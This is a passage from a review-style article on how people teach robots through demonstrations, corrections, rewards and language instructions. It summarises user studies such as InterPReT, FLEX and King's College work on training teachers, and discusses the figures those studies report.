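When each step was tested separately, the language model made a wrong edit in 8.6% of trials for adding, 5.7% for generalizing and 3.8% for masking. If these errors were independent, about one correction in six would contain at least one. The high scores in the table suggest that such errors rarely did much harm in those tests, but each score comes from only five random arrangements. FLEX used GPT-4o, and a newer model might make fewer mistakes.

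Twelve people, five of them new to robots, then typed their own corrections. They rated FLEX better at performing the task, understanding what they meant and avoiding unintended consequences than the method that can only add features. They did not find it significantly easier to use. Participants saw the robot only in simulation, because some of the competing methods made the arm move erratically. The researchers also showed them the path to aim for, so nobody had to put their own preferences into words.

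Later, the researchers combined the participants' corrections with demonstrations that experts had recorded on a physical arm, and FLEX again learned the intended reward. This is good evidence that FLEX can handle ordinary people's phrasing, but it does not show that a novice could teach a physical robot this way from start to finish.

### Having a language model write the policy

A language model can also write the policy itself. In Chen, Jain and colleagues' *A Few Words Go a Long Way* (2026), the model writes a program that combines ready-made tools for finding objects, choosing grasps and moving the arm. When the robot fails, the user says something like "grasp the cup a little bit more to the left". The model rewrites the program and saves the lesson as a short rule or piece of code, which it rereads before every later task.

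A physical robot arm succeeded in 65 of 80 attempts across eight tasks when an expert corrected it, and in 30 when another AI model did. Chen and colleagues suggest that people are better at noticing mistakes such as the gripper letting go of an object too far above the table.

They also had six people teach the arm to stand a cup upright on a table and then a box on a shelf. The lessons from the cup reduced the average number of corrections for the box from 4.67 to 0.83 per trial. Without any corrections on the box, the arm succeeded for four of the six people when it had their earlier lessons and for none when it didn't. The two people for whom it failed even with their lessons were among the three who had corrected it only once on the cup. If the robot happens to grasp the cup well, the user has no reason to correct it, so the robot stores no lesson for the next time it grasps badly.

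### InterPReT

In these code-writing systems, the language model chooses the numbers as well as the logic. Zhu, Oh and Simmons (2026), in *InterPReT*, leave the numbers to demonstrations. Their system, from Carnegie Mellon University, uses instructions to decide what the policy calculates and demonstrations to decide how strongly each part affects the rest. It works in a loop:

1. The user types instructions, such as "slow down before turns", and demonstrates the task.
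2. A language model lists the quantities that the instructions involve, describes in plain English how they should affect one another, and writes this structure as a program.
3. Training adjusts the weights in the program so that its actions match the demonstrations as closely as possible.
4. The user reads the description, watches the policy perform from any starting point she likes, and adds or removes instructions and demonstrations.

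Zhu and colleagues illustrate this with a policy that keeps a car at a constant speed. If the car is travelling at 40 and the desired speed is 60, the policy multiplies the difference of 20 by 0.01, so it presses the accelerator by 0.2 and does not brake.

The desired speed and the multiplier are weights, so they are learned from the user's driving. Suppose she presses the accelerator by 0.3 at a speed of 40 and by 0.1 at a speed of 60. Only a desired speed of 70 and a multiplier of 0.01 fit both, since 0.01 × (70 − 40) = 0.3 and 0.01 × (70 − 60) = 0.1. Two moments of driving are enough because the structure has two unknown numbers. An ordinary neural network has far more, and from the same data it might learn to set the accelerator based on a wobble in her steering.

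The study used a racing game rather than a physical robot. The policies received exact measurements of the car and the track ahead, whereas a robot would have to extract these from camera images. Zhu and colleagues analysed results from 34 people, of whom 29 had little or no experience of developing AI. After practising with a gamepad, half taught the car with instructions and demonstrations. The other half gave only demonstrations, which trained an ordinary neural network. Everyone could teach and test for as long as they liked, and could earn a bonus of up to $5 depending on how fast their policy drove.

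On the track used for teaching, the two groups' policies drove about equally fast, with average speeds of 51.5 with instructions and 49.6 without. The instruction group needed 44% less demonstration data, at 5,455 time steps against 9,699. Zhu and colleagues call these numbers of demonstrations, but they must be time steps, because nobody could record thousands of demonstrations in a session of about half an hour. At 1,000 steps per 40 seconds, they come to about 3.6 and 6.5 minutes of driving. The instruction group's sessions were still longer on average, at 36 minutes against 28, although this difference could be due to chance.

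The two groups' policies differed more clearly in conditions that the users had not prepared them for:

| Test | Advantage in average speed with instructions | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Ten unseen tracks | 8.1 | 1.8 to 14.4 |
| Unusual starting positions on the familiar track | 8.5 | 0.9 to 16.0 |
| Random disturbances to the controls | 11.0 | 1.6 to 20.4 |

The intervals are wide, but all three advantages are statistically significant. Both groups rated the system equally usable, averaging 27.8 on a standard questionnaire.

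People who had given instructions thought more highly of their policy on the familiar track, although it was no faster there. Their expectations for unseen tracks, where their policies did have an advantage, were not significantly higher than the other group's. With 17 people in each group, the study could have missed a small difference in expectations. Participants had also tested their policies only on the familiar track and never saw the other group's policies, so they had little basis for judging how theirs would compare on new tracks. A robot's owner at home would be in a similar position, because seeing how it handles today's dishes tells her little about how it will handle different ones.

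The written description gives the teacher some help. One participant, who did not know how to code, read that the policy slowed down according to a quantity called "border" and then told the car to go at full speed where "border<0.4", effectively editing a program. However, the language model writes the description before training fits the weights, so the description explains the policy's structure but not everything the policy learns from the demonstrations.

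### "Go faster than I did"

Suppose a user drives cautiously, training sets the desired speed to 70, and she then types "go faster than I did". InterPReT can't follow this instruction. Even if the language model labels the desired speed "fast speed", training still fits it to her driving, so the value stays at 70. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest adding reinforcement learning so that the car could practise at higher speeds. Simply raising the number could send the car off the track, because nobody has shown it how to take a bend at 90.

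FLEX has a similar limitation because it uses words only to choose features, not to set their weights. If the owner says "Stay even further away from the laptop", it can identify the laptop as relevant, but it ignores "even further".

The system in *Bidirectional Human-Robot Communication for Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) can handle some comparisons. It turns "faster" into a multiplier of the robot's current speed, so "a bit faster" might become 1.2. It can also ask a follow-up question if the request is unclear. However, the comparison is with what the robot is doing now, not with the user's demonstration of the task.

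### "Be careful"

An owner who says "be careful" as the robot picks up a full glass could mean that it should move slowly, keep the glass upright, stay away from the table edge or grip more gently. These can conflict, since a gentler grip makes the glass more likely to slip.

Even words that refer only to force are hard to translate into numbers. The robot in *Tabero* (2026) used an average force of 3.7 newtons for "gently" and "softly" and 32.4 newtons for "firmly" and "tightly", all words it had learned in training. For "lightly", which it had not learned, it used 14.5 newtons, almost four times as much as for "gently". For "forcefully", it used 18.1 newtons, little more than half as much as for "firmly". It succeeded in 52% of attempts when asked to be gentle, compared with 86% for "firmly" and "tightly".

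The right force depends on the task as well as the word. In *Tactile-VLA* (2025), a robot applied 1.98 newtons for "firmly" in one task and 4.68 newtons for "softly" in another. A user who has learned how much force the robot applies to a plug when told "softly" can't assume that it will apply the same force to a wine glass.

A demonstration can help clarify a vague instruction. In *Masked IRL*, Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025) gave a language model an instruction such as "Stay away", together with a demonstration and the shortest path between the same two points. If the demonstration curves around a laptop that the shortest path would pass over, "Stay away" probably means to stay away from the laptop. The model recovered the intended instruction 76.4% of the time. The test was fairly easy, since the user could be referring to only three things and expressed one preference at a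 time.

A robot could also ask what the user means. *CATWAY* (2026) uses a language model to judge whether an instruction is clear, ambiguous, infeasible or unsafe. It defines an instruction as ambiguous if several reasonable readings lead to different actions, a definition that "Be careful" fits well.

### Rules with unstated exceptions

An owner who says "Cups go on the shelf by the kettle" does not mean dirty cups, broken cups, or the child's cup, which has to stay low. A check for ambiguity may well miss these exceptions because the instruction seems clear. A language model can probably fill in the exceptions for dirty and broken cups, because most people would make them too, but someone has to tell it about the child's cup. The FLEX paper likewise reports that its method handles widely shared preferences easily but breaks down for personal or counterintuitive ones. A better language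 model would not solve this, since the missing information is about one household.

The model can also extend a rule too far. If FLEX broadens "Keep drinks away from my laptop" to all electronics, that may include the electric kettle, and the robot may start avoiding the place where the cups belong. Whether this happens depends on the descriptive properties listed for each object. *GIFT* (2026), which presents a related method for generalizing from a person's intent, warns that language models can vary unpredictably in how broadly they interpret that intent. GIFT's method does not yet refrain from generalizing when it is uncertain.

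The owner could avoid this by stating every exception in advance, but then she would be doing much of a programmer's work. She could more realistically correct the robot when it gets an exception wrong, as long as she is there to see the mistake and it is harmless.

### What the language model adds

When a language model chooses the features, guesses the purpose of a correction and writes the code, its assumptions partly determine what the robot learns. One participant in Ge and colleagues' study liked this because it "would add interactive details that I did not consider". In FLEX, the model may choose to drop the bowl even though the user never mentioned bowls.

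InterPReT's users left even more to the model. Given an instruction to stay in the middle of the road, the model inferred that steering should depend on the position and direction of the track ahead and on the car's own heading. It also set whether each of these should turn the wheel left or right, and their starting weights. Participants wrote only about 55 tokens of instructions on average, or roughly 40 words, so the good results may have come mainly from the language model's knowledge of driving, with little contribution from the users' words.

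Zhu and colleagues tested this by retraining policies on the data from the 17 people who had given instructions. In one version, the language model designed the structure without seeing any instructions. In another, it used the instructions only to choose which quantities to feed into an ordinary neural network. The full system drove significantly faster than both versions in every test condition. Zhu and colleagues think the structure designed without instructions did worse because the model's assumptions could conflict with how people drove.

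The users' words therefore contributed something, but the comparison probably overstates how much. Participants chose their demonstrations while watching the full system's policies, and might have driven differently if they had been teaching one of the other systems. The comparison also doesn't measure how much the language model contributed. One way to measure that would be to give the same instructions and demonstrations to several language models and compare how the resulting policies drive.

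That contribution affects whose behaviour the robot ends up with and which mistakes the user can fix. Her demonstrations can correct a poor starting weight chosen by the model. But if the model leaves the sharpness of the next bend out of the structure, she can't teach the policy to slow down for sharp bends in particular, however carefully she drives. She would have to notice the omission, either in the description or in the way the car drives, and type another instruction.

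## The human abilities that teaching relies on

Being a good driver helps someone see that the car she is teaching with InterPReT takes sharp bends too fast, but driving skill isn't enough for her to know what the policy lacks.

### What each signal asks of the teacher

Teaching a robot draws on at least seven abilities. The table shows how much each teaching signal depends on them. These ratings are judgments based on how the methods work, not measurements.

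| Ability | Demonstration | Correction | Evaluation | Ranking | Instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowing the task, including its unusual cases | High | High | Some | Some | High |
| Judging whether a result is good | Some | High | High | High | Some |
| Noticing an error in time to act | Low | High | Some | Low | Low |
| Moving consistently | High | Some | Low | Low | Low |
| Putting a rule into words | Low | Low | Low | Low | High |
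| Imagining what the robot has and hasn't learned | High | Some | Some | Low | High |
| Knowing when to stop teaching | High | Some | Some | Low | Some |

Slow reactions matter little when a teacher records demonstrations, because she can delete a bad one and record it again. But when she takes over from a robot during a task, a second's delay can result in a broken cup. Ranking requires the least from the teacher, because the robot can replay both attempts, choose which pair to show and work out when more questions would no longer help. The ratings can change with the interface. For example, a spoken correction requires no strength, but the teacher has to put it into words.

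Someone can be very good at a task and still know too little of it to teach it. Cruz, Magg and colleagues tested this with simulated robots in *Improving interactive reinforcement learning* (2019). The robots learned to wipe a table by trial and error, and some of them then advised new learners on what to do next. A robot that had specialised in the shortest way of doing the job collected the most reward in its own training (333 points), while one that had practised both ways about equally scored −13. But the learners advised by the second robot improved faster and earned more, because their adviser could also give good advice in situations the specialist had rarely or never met. An owner who always stacks her cups the same way may similarly not know what to advise when the robot stacks them differently.

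In the same simulations, reliable advice mattered more than frequent advice. When a quarter of the advice was wrong, learners did not do significantly better than alone, and they did slightly worse as they got more of it. When all the advice was right, they did much better even if they followed only a quarter of it. No people took part, and a wrong move in this task often ended the attempt, so human teachers may be able to make more mistakes and still help.

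### The teacher's picture of the learner

While teaching, a person forms a picture of what the robot can already do and how it learns. Researchers call this her mental model of the learner. She uses it to choose what to show next and decide when to stop.

Suppose an owner teaches her robot to unload cups using ten examples, all from the front of the dishwasher rack. A child would realise that cups at the back come out the same way, but the robot may not. If the owner then watches it unload another cup from the front, she will probably conclude that it has learned the job.

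Sena and Howard (2019), in *Quantifying Teaching Behaviour in Robot Learning from Demonstration*, turn this problem into two measures. B is the set of cases the robot should handle, and R is the set it can handle after training. *Teaching efficacy* is the share of the task that the robot has learned:

ε = |R ∩ B| / |B|

*Teaching efficiency* divides this by the number of demonstrations:

η = ε / (number of demonstrations)

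If the rack has 20 positions and the robot can unload 15 of them after five demonstrations, efficacy is 0.75 and efficiency is 0.15. If the owner then gives five more demonstrations from the front and the robot can still unload only 15, efficacy stays at 0.75 but efficiency falls to 0.075.

The teacher cannot see R. She estimates it from the few attempts she watches and from what she already believes about robots. Sena and Howard trace two common faults to this estimate:

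- **Gaps**, which they call undemonstrated states, are cases the robot still can't handle when the teacher stops. She has overestimated what it learned.
- **Redundant demonstrations** are so similar to earlier ones that the robot learns almost nothing from them. She has underestimated what it had already learned.

They call redundant demonstrations "ambiguous", which can be confusing because the word usually describes a demonstration that fits more than one rule. For example, if every cup the owner puts on the shelf by the kettle is blue, the robot can't determine whether the shelf is for cups or for blue things. Their count includes plain mistakes, such as picking up a different object from the one the teacher had chosen, but it doesn't identify demonstrations that fit more than one rule.

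In Sena and Howard's first experiment, 30 people with no background in robotics or machine learning guided a small arm by hand through a flat maze. The robot had to learn to reach the goal from anywhere in a start zone, and the researchers tested it from 140 points. Without feedback, only seven people taught it reasonably well, and people tended to give too few demonstrations. In another phase, after each demonstration, a screen showed the robot's path from every test point, in green if it would succeed and in red if it would fail. Everyone's robot then learned to reach the goal from almost anywhere in the zone.

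Median efficiency rose from 7.6% without on-screen feedback to 13.4% with it. The paper reports an improvement of about 180%, but the second figure is about 1.8 times the first, an increase of 76%. Rules about where to demonstrate next brought the median to 14.0%, which was not a significant further gain. The same people moved the arm with and without the screen, so clumsiness can't explain their lower efficiency without it. They appear to have worked without feedback first, so practice may account for part of the gain.

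The second experiment took place at a plant nursery. Its 36 participants worked there and knew how to sort plants, but had no background in robotics. They taught a larger arm to pick any plant from a tray of 100 and drop it in a bin. Each person taught the task three times, for up to 15 minutes a time, with one of four kinds of feedback:

| Feedback during teaching | Mean efficiency | Demonstrations of the wrong plant | Redundant demonstrations | Gaps |
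|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.8% | 4 | 54 | 499 |
| Robot repeats the latest demonstration | 13.9% | 0 | 51 | 619 |
| Teacher chooses which plants the robot tries | 15.3% | 3 | 39 | 485 |
| Robot tries the four corner plants and the middle one | 23.5% | 3 | 6 | 827 |

Seeing the robot repeat the latest demonstration may have helped people catch slips, but it didn't show them how the robot would do on the other 99 plants. People who could test the robot on any plant did little better than those with no feedback, so they apparently didn't know which tests would be informative. Practice alone did not help either, since efficiency did not rise significantly from one session to the next across the groups.

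The teachers in the last row got more out of each demonstration but left the robot less capable than the group without feedback did. Each test took about 25 seconds, so running five after every demonstration used up two minutes and left time for only a few demonstrations. Each group had nine people who taught three times each, for a total of 2,700 plants. If the gaps are totals over all those sessions, the robots in the last row failed on 31% of the plants, compared with 18% for the group without feedback. For an owner who wants all her dishes put away, efficacy matters more than efficiency.

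People can also be wrong about what a single example conveys. In *Improving Human-Robot Teaching by Quantifying and Reducing Mental Model Mismatch* (Richter, Wersing and Vollmer, 2025), 150 people taught a virtual robot the rules of a puzzle online. On each of up to 25 turns, a person showed the robot three tokens and typed what they meant to teach. The robot did not use the text and learned only from features that were the same on all three tokens or different on all three. Someone who wanted to teach "different shapes and colors" but showed two circles and a square, each a different colour, taught it only about colours.

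A third of the participants got no feedback after each turn, and their robots reached 68% of the maximum score. Another third learned only whether the robot had picked anything up, and their robots reached 73%. The rest learned how well the lesson matched what they had meant to teach, and their robots reached 81%, though the lead over the 73% group was only just significant in a one-sided test. Richter and colleagues conclude that this last group understood the robot better, but all three groups rated the correctness of their own mental model at just over 2 out of 5, and the last group gave the lowest rating. Good feedback may therefore improve people's teaching without making them confident that they understand the robot.

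### What people do unprompted

People often teach robots in ways that don't fit the signal the designer had in mind. In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz and Breazeal (2006) let people train a simulated robot by giving it rewards. The learning algorithm treated each reward as a judgement of what the robot had just done, but people also used rewards to steer what it did next. If an owner presses "good" to urge the robot towards the kettle shelf while it is holding a cup over the sink, such an algorithm reinforces holding the cup over the sink. Thomaz and Breazeal then changed the robot so that people could also guide it, and a second study found significant improvements on several measures of learning.

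People in these studies gave more positive than negative feedback, as later researchers also found. They also changed how they gave rewards as they came to understand the learner better, according to *Sophie's Kitchen*, an MIT Media Lab summary named after the game they played. The summary suggests that the learner should make its intentions visible, for instance by looking at the object it is about to use. *Socially Guided Machine Learning* (Thomaz, Breazeal and colleagues, 2006) reports follow-up studies with 200 people in which the learner's transparency affected the instruction they gave.

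People build whole lessons when they have fewer restrictions. In *Unpacking Human Teachers' Intentions for Natural Interactive Task Learning* (2021), Ramaraj, Ortiz and Mohan asked ten people to teach a "robot" to build walls from coloured blocks on a shared screen. The participants knew that one of the researchers was playing the robot. The researcher followed a script in which the robot could learn a word from a single example, and said "I don't know right of" if someone used that phrase before teaching it.

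Ramaraj and colleagues sorted the instructions by purpose. People introduced new ideas, added to earlier ones, tested the robot, corrected it, and revised their own instructions when it didn't understand. One person built a blue wall, then scattered the blocks and said "This is not a blue wall." Another gave a complicated verbal definition of a vertical line, then pointed to an example when the robot didn't understand.

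The participants differed greatly in how they taught. One finished in 46 turns of conversation and another needed 223. A literature student began with colours and shapes and worked up to walls, while a participant with a robotics background started by building a wall, explaining it along the way. A robot that must be taught in a fixed order would suit only some of these teachers.

People also adapt their teaching to a live robot's mistakes. *Teaching is a Process* (Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens, 2026) examined how people would teach without this interaction by showing 34 participants videos of two simulated robots learning by trial and error. One robot had to clean a room without hitting vases, and the other had to push a box of medication across a table. Participants saw an early, a middle and a late stage of each robot's training and wrote how they would help it, giving 204 answers in total.

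Hilpert and colleagues describe the answers with a framework called TOSS (triggers, objectives, signals and strategies). One person wanted to encourage "shorter, more precise movements" because the robot sometimes lurched sideways. The lurching is the trigger, precision is the objective, the advice is the signal, and coaching the robot through its attempts is the strategy.

Participants did not always want to coach the robot. Some answered like engineers and wanted to give it a better sensor or gripper. Others answered like designers and wanted to make the task easier, for example by having fewer vases. Some would have deliberately held back, either to let the robot explore or because they thought it had mastered the task. A system that accepts only ratings or demonstrations cannot use most of these ideas.

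Many people also wanted to tell the robot facts, such as where the furniture was or what its goal was. This assumes that the robot has an internal model of the world to which it can add such facts. The robots in the videos learned only from numerical rewards, so they could not have used a map. The study shows what people would like to do rather than what they do when a robot reacts to them. Of its 34 participants, 26 were men.

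Teachers can also be wrong about when a robot learns, or whether it is learning at all. Dallas, Dallas and Louie (2026), in *Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics*, propose a scale for how closely learning follows teaching:

- **No coupling:** nothing the person does changes what the robot has learned.
- **Singular coupling:** the robot updates once, usually after the session.
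- **Iterative coupling:** it updates between attempts or parts of a task.
- **Step coupling:** it updates continuously.

Hybrid systems combine several of these. Dallas and colleagues started from the 195 works that Baraka and colleagues cite and kept 20. They placed each study on the scale twice, once for how the robot actually learned and once for how the learning appeared to the teacher.

In some of these studies, the robot learned nothing, but its scripted gaze and reactions made it seem to follow the lesson. Teachers responded by exaggerating their movements and adjusting their timing, which did not change the robot's later behaviour. When the robot updated only after the session, people tended to give redundant demonstrations. But in one such study, the robot simply moved to a new position between demonstrations, and people came to value varied examples more. A misleading cue can therefore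 improve teaching, though it may also lead the teacher to overestimate the robot. These patterns are tentative because some positions on the scale rest on only three or four studies of quite different tasks.

### Attention, speed and strength

Most interactive methods assume that the teacher is watching. If she looks away while the robot puts a cup in the wrong place, she says nothing, and some systems treat silence as approval. She may also be silent because she is satisfied, wants to see whether the robot can manage alone, or has given up. One of Hilpert and colleagues' participants wrote, "I have reached the end of my wisdom."

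Reaction time matters most when the software has to guess which action a person is judging. In the TAMER test that matched each button press to actions 0.2 to 0.6 seconds earlier, if someone took 0.9 seconds to respond, her press would count towards later actions than the one she meant. The robot would then learn the wrong thing even if her judgement were sound. Designers could reduce this problem by measuring each user's delay, or avoid it by pausing the robot until the user responds.

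The effect of unsteady movement on demonstrations and takeovers depends on its pattern. Training on squared error averages out much of the shaking in a teacher's hand if the hand shakes equally in all directions and there are enough examples. But if a weak shoulder makes her stop short of the shelf every time, the learned motion stops short too, and more demonstrations don't help. The interface can also make a steady person's data worse, as happened when novices used ordinary takeovers to correct the almond-scooping robot.

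Reactions generally slow with age, and tremor and weakness become more common, so older people may do better with rankings or with a robot that asks questions and waits for answers. This is a guess based on what the methods demand, because the studies described here don't compare older and younger teachers. Richter and colleagues' participants were aged 18 to 70 but averaged 35. An older person may also have decades of experience with the task, which matters for every signal in the table.

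### Teaching by people with disabilities

Assistive robots are one of the main reasons for making robots teachable, but few studies have disabled people do the teaching. The closest to a full example is Shankar, Ding and Gao (2026), in *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning*. Ten adults with partial or complete paralysis watched videos of a mobile robot fetching things in a kitchen. They then expressed their preferences about its speed, its distance from them and how often it should announce what it was doing. Each of them used three methods:

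- **A questionnaire** took 4 minutes 10 seconds on average.
- **Comparing pairs of settings** would have required 153 choices. Participants had managed about 41 when the researchers stopped them after 30 minutes.
- **Speaking or typing freely** took 6 minutes 16 seconds. The longest response was 226 words and the shortest was four.

Participants found free comments much less demanding than the comparisons. They also rated commenting less mentally and physically demanding than the questionnaire, although it took two minutes longer.

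A language model turned the comments into rules, such as keeping a greater distance when approaching the user's side. Participants largely agreed that the settings suited them, and three occupational therapists judged the rules safe and faithful to what people had asked for. The robot has not yet run these rules, so nobody knows whether participants would still like them with the arm moving beside their wheelchair.

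The result for comparisons applies more to asking every possible question than to comparisons in general. At 44 seconds each, all 153 would have taken almost two hours, but six, the number people answered for each preference with CRED, would have taken less than five minutes. Shankar and colleagues argue that even methods that select which questions to ask are too demanding for people with severe impairments, but they did not test one. Their own method requires speech or typing, and they did not test it with people who can do neither.

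Other studies show that people with limited arm movement can operate a robot, which is a first step towards demonstrating a task. In *Adaptive Control in Assistive Application* (2024), Goldau, Pascher and colleagues gave 24 such people a system that shares control of a robot arm with the user. The participants completed a high proportion of 81 trials of an everyday task, whichever of three input devices they used. They controlled the robot but did not teach it. A learning system could record their actions as demonstrations, though the recordings would contain the software's choices as well as theirs.

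*Multiple Ways of Working with Users to Develop Physically Assistive Robots* (2024) comes closer to home use. Ten people with motor impairments remotely operated a robot to do kitchen tasks, and one man used it freely in his home during several week-long stays. He chose tasks he wanted to do and said what should change. The researchers then extended the system for him, so his feedback reached the robot only through them.

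### Experience of teaching people

Nearly everyone has shown a child how to tie a shoe or a colleague how to use the printer. Ramaraj and colleagues describe this teaching experience as the basis of their field, since people could use the same skills to teach a robot. Baraka and colleagues hope users will be able to teach robots as they would "train pets, children, or junior colleagues".

Almost anyone can give a robot teaching signals, but many people can't tell which ones it needs. Without any training, people explain, give examples, test the learner and try another way when it fails. All ten participants in Ramaraj and colleagues' study completed their task, but the learner was a person who could learn a word from one example and often say what they didn't know. With robots that learned from whatever examples they got, 23 of 30 people failed to teach a route through a maze reasonably well,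 and nursery workers did not clearly improve over three sessions.

One likely reason is that a human learner does part of the teacher's work. A new colleague asks about unusual cases, looks puzzled when something is unclear and guesses the purpose of an instruction. People who have only taught other people may never have learned to teach without this help.

Several habits from teaching people also work well with robots. Breaking a job into parts helps if the robot can learn them separately. Contrasting examples, such as a blue wall and something that is not a blue wall, can show the robot where a rule stops applying. Testing the robot is useful as long as the test differs from the lesson. For example, an owner who has demonstrated with cups from the front of the rack could ask for one from the back.

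Other habits cause trouble because the robot interprets them differently:

- **Encouraging a learner before it acts.** Many algorithms credit the praise to whatever the robot did last.
- **Praising improvement.** An algorithm that expects a fixed standard may learn that a mediocre result is good enough.
- **Exaggerating a movement to make it clearer.** A child sees the point of the exaggeration, while a robot trained to copy may reproduce it.
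- **Explaining the background.** A policy without language input gains nothing from hearing why the child's cup has to stay low.
- **Taking attentive behaviour as a sign of understanding.** A robot can follow the teacher's hand with its camera without updating its policy at all.

Whether a habit helps can depend on the robot. If the owner explains about the child's cup to a system that uses a language model, the explanation may be the most useful thing she gives it. If she says the same thing while guiding the arm of a robot that records only joint positions, the robot won't record it, though either robot may nod in response.

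## Training teachers and helping them teach

If a robot doesn't understand its owner's explanations, she could learn what kind of teaching works with that type of robot. The robot could also show her what it has learned and ask for the lessons it still needs, or its software could make better use of imperfect lessons. Training takes her time, the robot's questions interrupt her, and software that corrects her lessons may change what she meant.

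### Demonstrations that succeed but teach little

In *Training Humans to Teach Robots*, Sun, Zhu and Howard (2026) tested whether a demonstration can be judged by whether it completes the task, as most people would judge it. At King's College London, they wrote scripts that made a simulated arm grasp an object or insert a peg, so that every demonstration succeeded without a collision. In one kind of dataset, the arm always used the same sort of path, gripper angle and pace. Each of the other kinds varied one of these and kept the other two fixed. For each kind, they made four datasets of 30 demonstrations, trained a diffusion policy on each dataset and ran ten rollouts of every policy.

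| What varied, apart from the starting position | Success at grasping | Success at inserting a peg |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 87.5% | 62.5% |
| Path | 10% | 12.5% |
| Gripper angle | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Timing | 2.5% | 0% |

On average, variation lowered the success rate by 70 percentage points. Even variation in timing, which seems the most harmless of the three kinds, can make demonstrations conflict. If the owner only sometimes pauses above a cup before gripping it, the same camera image is paired with "stay" in one demonstration and "go down" in another. A diffusion policy can in principle learn both, but 30 demonstrations spread over many variants contain few examples of each. This explanation is likely, but Sun and colleagues didn't test it. The size of the drop also depends on how much variation the scripts added, so it doesn't measure how much ordinary people's inconsistency lowers the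 success rate.

The starting positions in all of these datasets were random, so the result does not necessarily conflict with Sena and Howard's finding that near-identical demonstrations waste the teacher's effort. A teacher of this kind of robot should vary the situations she shows but handle them the same way.

### Practice with cues, tests without them

Sun and colleagues then tried to teach people this consistency. Their 20 novices, who knew nothing about robotics, wore a headset and moved real objects by hand while keeping their fingertips aligned with a virtual gripper. Software worked out the matching arm movements. During training, half of the novices also saw three cues in the headset:

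- a tube around the recommended path, with movement outside it shown in red
- coloured layers on the sides of the object where the gripper should close, and a gripper that turned red if it tilted more than 15 degrees from pointing straight down
- a speed bar that turned red above twice a reference speed

Before any training, everyone gave 30 demonstrations of lifting a prism and 30 of lifting a cube. They then practised with the prism 90 more times, ten people with the cues and ten without. Afterwards, the researchers removed the cues and collected 30 new demonstrations of each task from everyone. They trained a separate policy on each person's demonstrations of each task and ran each policy ten times on a physical arm.

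| Task | With cues in practice: before | After | Without cues in practice: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift the prism | 14% | 75% | 17% | 15% |
| Lift the cube | 22% | 91% | 22% | 25% |
| Put two objects in a bowl in a set order | – | 55% | – | 0% |

Every person who had practised with the cues improved more on the prism and the cube than every person who had practised without them. Nobody had seen cues for the cube or the bowl, so people had learned something they could apply to other objects. Practice without the cues produced no improvement, which is consistent with the nursery workers who did not clearly improve over three sessions.

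The demonstrations became more consistent, as the cues were meant to make them. Before training, the gripper's angle as it closed on the prism differed by an average of about 19 degrees between demonstrations by the same person. Afterwards it differed by about 4 degrees, while the other group's average stayed at about 21.

The study had no group that was simply told to do the task the same way every time. That advice might have produced part of the gain without a headset. It probably wouldn't have produced all of it, since people can't easily see that their grip has shifted by 15 degrees.

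### Two months later

The same 20 people returned about two months later and taught new tasks without cues or a refresher. In one task, the arm had to go around an obstacle to reach an object. Each person demonstrated going left 30 times and going right 30 times, and Sun and colleagues trained one policy on all 60 demonstrations. The robots taught by the trained group succeeded in 48.5% of rollouts, compared with 24.5% for the control group, and they used both routes. People who had learned to be consistent could therefore still teach more than one solution, though the researchers had told them how often to show each one.

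Everyone also taught the robot to pick up five kinds of fruit, with 30 demonstrations and a new policy for each. Success averaged 84.6% for the trained group and 45.6% for the controls. The trained group still had an advantage, but nobody repeated the original tasks, so it is unclear how much of that advantage had faded. The gap was smaller than with the prism and cube, but fruit may have been easier to teach, since the controls also did much better with it.

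Another ten novices used ARCap, which warns people of problems while they record. They recorded the same number of demonstrations and kept the warnings throughout, but their robots succeeded only 20% of the time with the prism, 27% with the cube and never with the bowl. ARCap's warnings concern the view, the speed, collisions and positions the arm cannot reach. They help people make movements that the robot can carry out, but don't show whether a movement resembles the previous one. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison does not isolate the effect of when people receive feedback. The comparison is better evidence for giving people feedback on consistency than for giving feedback before recording rather than during it.

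The differences are large for such a small study, but they come from ten people per group in one laboratory, with one robot, one type of policy and objects that stayed still on a table. The "best" way to demonstrate was the best of only four candidates, three of which added variation to the fourth. A policy with more data or a different design might benefit from some of that variation.

Earlier studies from the same laboratory had similar results. *Training Humans to Train Robots Dynamic Motor Skills* (2021) reports an experiment with 32 novices in which training reduced the error in the skill the robot learned by up to 66.5%. In 2024, Zhu and colleagues at King's ran two experiments with 32 people each. After each demonstration, an arrow showed trainees the correct action next to their own. Over eight practice rounds, this cut the error by an average of 79% on the practised skill and 64%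 on a new one. The researchers could calculate the correct action because they had chosen the formula the robot was supposed to learn, but nobody has such a formula for a task like putting away dishes. The 2026 study avoids this problem by checking which demonstrations lead to working policies.

### Training people to give rewards

A person who rates a robot's actions can also learn to do it better, although what she has to learn may seem strange. Sun, Zhu and Howard (2025), in *Training People to Reward Robots*, asked 20 novices to score the movements of a small arm that had to reach a target. The ideal score, which the novices did not know, was

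−0.01 × (distance from the target² + size of the step²)

with both lengths in millimetres. A step of 20 millimetres taken 30 millimetres from the target therefore scores −0.01 × (900 + 400) = −13, whether it goes towards the target or directly away from it. Most people would surely want to score the two differently. The algorithm does not need them to, because it adds up future scores as well. After a step towards the target, the arm is 10 millimetres away and loses only 1 point for distance at the next step. After a step away from it, the arm is 50 millimetres away and loses 25. Someone who also gives extra points for the right direction is therefore rewarding it twice.

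Half of the novices trained with a second slider that showed the ideal score next to their own. The exercises first kept distance and step size constant, then changed direction, distance and step size in turn, and ended with random mixtures. Afterwards, the error in this group's scores was 83% lower, and the robot's path was 89% closer to the ideal one. The other half did not improve significantly.

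The evidence for transfer is weaker. When the target was a line instead of a point, the trained group's scoring error fell by 64%. The robot's path error fell by 70%, which Sun and colleagues present in their abstract as a benefit of the training, but the change was not statistically significant (p = 0.27). They suggest that several policies can earn the same total reward on this task, so more accurate scoring need not lead to a better path. The study therefore shows that people can transfer what they learned about scoring, but not that robots learn new skills better as a result.

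MacGlashan and colleagues found that people praise improvement, and designed an algorithm called COACH to suit this habit. The King's researchers left their algorithm unchanged and trained people to give feedback differently. A person trained this way might do worse with a different robot. COACH, for example, could not tell a good step from a bad one if she gave both the same score. A household with two brands of robot might therefore need two kinds of training.

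### Robots that show what they have learned

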